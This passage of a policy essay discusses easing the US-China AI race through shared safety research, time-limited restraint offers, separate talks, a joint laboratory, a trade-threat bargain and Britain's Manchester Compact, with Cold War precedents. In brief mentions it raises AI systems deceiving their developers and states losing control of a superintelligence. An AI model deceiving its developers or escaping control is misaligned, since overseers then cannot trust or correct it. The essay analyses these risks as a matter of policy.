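Better facts about the rival can also help. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people misread what China can do when they think slower American development would let it win. The title refers to the late 1950s, when Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than they did, partly because Khrushchev boasted about missiles he didn't have. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful.

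Correcting the facts about the missile gap removed one argument for the build-up but did not stop it. Kennedy's government knew that the gap was imaginary and still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because the air force wanted even more and a smaller programme would have been hard to defend in Congress.

### Safety research that pays in any case

Even a convinced fatalist has a reason to want American AI systems to stay under American control, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend that a country do safety research it can carry out alone and give away the results. As a precedent, they cite permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

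Sharing safeguards could make a disaster much less likely. In the earlier example about company safeguards, the chance of at least one disaster was about 6% when only one of two developers used them, and it would be about 2% if both did.

Sharing safety methods has two weaknesses. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more destructive. Tests that reveal when a system is deceiving its developers are therefore probably safer to share than training methods that make it a more capable agent. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success could make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

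This measure also does not change the race. It makes fatalism less harmful without reducing it, though a gift might reduce it by signaling that the giver does not want a race.

### Offers that expire

A government can also limit how much it would lose by misjudging its rival. Washington might hold back its most capable new models for 90 days of testing, announce that it would continue only if China did the same, and let the commitment lapse if China refused. It would lose at most 90 days, and less if research continued in the meantime. It could therefore try this without much trust in China.

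Setting the expiry date in advance also addresses Lewis Strauss's worry about the hydrogen bomb, that other governments might take a reversed promise as a sign of hostile intent. The end of a 90-day commitment should not alarm them, because they would have known the date from the start.

Unilateral offers of restraint have a mixed record. In 1963 Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless other countries did, and a test ban treaty followed soon after. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without negotiating a treaty. But when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 18 months from August 1985, the United States did not join him. The offers that worked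 came when the other side already wanted something similar. The 1991 promises did not provide for inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of them.

### Keeping AI talks apart from trade

Thorbecke wants AI safety talks kept separate from the rest of the economic contest between the United States and China because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". She sets the talks a modest aim, which is for each side to see enough of what the other fears and is doing about it that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Separate talks might also calm Chinese fears that safety is another name for containment. And they could continue if a tariff dispute ended the trade talks, so nobody could cite silence on AI as proof that agreement was impossible.

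Rivals have negotiated arms control before while in conflict over other issues. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements less than three weeks after Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading. China has been less willing to keep negotiations separate from other disputes. It suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island.

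Keeping talks separate from trade would be particularly difficult with AI, because advanced chips are both the main object of the trade dispute and the easiest thing for an AI treaty to count. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks, with economic officials in charge. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, judge that neither country is ready to slow down but that they still have plenty to discuss. Separate talks are more useful for that kind of discussion than for negotiating a cap on development, which would inevitably affect trade.

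### Experts outside government

Unofficial contacts can test a claim that officials treat as settled. In the early 1980s, many American officials thought the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor its nuclear tests from Soviet soil. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences allowing this. By July, American scientists were running seismometers in Kazakhstan near the main Soviet test site.

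When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the scientists switch off their instruments during the explosions. The scientists had disproved the claim that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring, but they could not get either government to want a ban. A treaty banning all tests came nine years later.

In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers might test a monitoring device together in a data centre in each country. As an easier first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. But Chinese researchers can do such work only if their government tolerates it, and what they say abroad may not reflect what Chinese officials think.

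Official attitudes also affect whether outsiders work on pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing of the most advanced AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned in September 2026 that important groups might not engage with the idea until one of the two governments treated it as at least a possibility. If that is right, a government that calls pacing impossible discourages work that might show it is possible.

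### A laboratory that both countries run

Some researchers would go much further and concentrate the most advanced AI research in one international project. In principle this would remove the reason to race, since both countries would own the AI it built and would see each other's work every day. Rendall and colleagues compare the idea to the American plans of 1946 for an international atomic authority and expect similar obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected those plans, partly because they would have preserved the American lead while the authority was being set up.

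Rivals run some laboratories together. The United States, China and Russia are all partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. It is more than a decade behind schedule, but governments can tolerate the delay because no partner expects the reactor to decide a war.

A joint AI laboratory would also need strong verification, because each country would worry that the other was keeping its best researchers for a secret project at home. Either country could also learn from the laboratory's work and then leave. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so the partnership might lose its monopoly even if both countries stayed. They are more hopeful about joint research on safety alone, which could succeed even if everything else failed. Whoever built superintelligence first would then be more likely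 to know how to control it.

### Pairing an offer with a threat

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the premise that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It therefore argues that the United States should offer mutual pacing and be ready to throttle trade with China if it refuses. Unlike most of the other ideas, this proposal does not depend on goodwill. It also contradicts fatalism, because it assumes that China's choice depends on what America does.

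Like a threat of sabotage, this one works only if the target expects to escape the punishment by giving in. Let g be what China thinks it would gain by refusing the deal, and k what the trade restrictions would cost it. If China puts the chance of restrictions at a if it refuses and at b if it accepts, it should accept when

(a − b) × k > g

Suppose k is twice g. If China expects restrictions with 80% probability after refusing and 10% after accepting, the left side is 1.4 times g, and China should accept. If it thinks America would probably restrict trade even if it accepted, so that b is 60%, the left side falls to 0.4 times g, and China should refuse. The plan could therefore fail if Chinese officials expect America to contain China whatever it does, even if they all believe the threat.

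China's leaders may not believe an American threat to throttle their country's chip supply. At the end of 2025, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* argued that fear of disrupted trade was already reshaping American chip controls. The following month CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that the administration had effectively paused new competitive measures against China. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a full break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Throttling would cost less, but China could retaliate. The new chip controls of November 2026 make the threat somewhat more believable, though Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as still divided between using the controls as a bargaining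 tool and enforcing them strictly.

This plan is incompatible with Thorbecke's advice. Her approach suits exchanging information, which requires little sacrifice from either side. A real slowdown might need some pressure, but that pressure would confirm what many Chinese officials already suspect about safety talks.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has offered to bring the two sides together. In September 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

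- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, after the Miami summit in mid-December. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is due to publish proposed international standards before that summit. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wants an international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law.

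The compact could weaken fatalism by offering both governments terms that neither had proposed. Chinese officials could agree to British standards without seeming to give in to Washington, and American officials could do so without seeming to give in to Beijing. The G20 has also produced lasting institutions. At the London summit of April 2009, which Gordon Brown chaired, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which still coordinates financial regulation. But the banks had already failed by then, and no government thought it could come out of the crisis ahead of the others.

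Britain's record on AI is mixed. In November 2023 it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. At a later summit in Paris, in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Britain is also a close American ally, so China may doubt that it is a neutral broker.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("A 'Coalition of the Willing' for AI") summarises a Politico analysis that describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. Timing is another problem, because developers may release several generations of models before the Manchester summit, which *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) puts in November 2027.

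The guardrails also mostly concern developers. None caps the speed of development or gives one state a way to check another. A government certain of a race could sign all four, though the third would constrain it if the independent experts included foreigners.

### False optimism

The strongest objection is that reassurance can be as wrong as fatalism, and that a rival who cheats will benefit from it. In August 1919 the British cabinet told its armed forces to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, and successive governments renewed this "Ten Year Rule" until 1932. Military spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932. Most of that fall was ordinary demobilisation, but by then Britain had lost much of the industry it needed to rearm against Hitler.

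In 1935 Britain made a naval agreement with Germany that capped the German fleet at 35% of the size of Britain's. Germany understated the size of its new battleships and renounced the agreement four years later. The cheating did limited harm, because the German fleet was still below the 35% limit when war began. The agreement did more harm by excusing Germany's breach of the Treaty of Versailles, because this rewarded Hitler for rearming and angered France.

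The earlier treaty example shows how optimism can lead a government to skip monitoring it needs. To a government that put the chance of cheating at 10%, the treaty was worth 7 without monitoring, and monitoring added only 1.6. If monitoring cost 2, that government would go without it. But if the chance of cheating was really 50%, the unmonitored treaty would be worth −5. A monitored treaty would have been worth 3.1, or 1.1 after the cost of monitoring, so the government was right to sign a treaty but should have included monitoring.

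So the objection is much stronger against measures that expose a country before it can tell whether its rival is complying:

| Measure | What a country loses if its rival cheats | Does the measure survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the odds with and without a deal | Nothing directly | Yes, if forecasters revise the odds when they see cheating |
| Safety research at home | Nothing | Yes |
| Sharing safety research | Its rival's systems may become more useful | Yes for tests; doubtful for training methods |
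| Offers that expire | Up to the length of the offer | Yes, if the offer is short |
| Separate talks and expert contacts | Some time and perhaps some secrets | Yes, if nobody treats talking as proof of compliance |
| A joint laboratory | Its most advanced methods | No, until verification is much better |
| An offer of pacing with a trade threat | Its lead, until it notices | Only with good detection and a believable threat |
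| The Manchester Compact | Little, because it asks for little | Yes, but mainly for its independent checks |

A weakness of the objection is its assumption that people who aren't reassured will be vigilant. Fatalists may neglect cooperative monitoring too, and so know less about the rival.

A government can guard against its own future optimism by committing to monitor its rival before relations improve. The Joint Chiefs' demand for better detection in 1963 had something of this effect. An AI agreement could commit several years of verification funding at the start, so that no one would be tempted to cut it after a friendly summit. But the Joint Chiefs also demanded continued underground tests, which helped keep the arms race going. Conditions meant to protect a country from cheating should therefore include funding for monitoring the rival and exclude anything that lets the race continue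 elsewhere.
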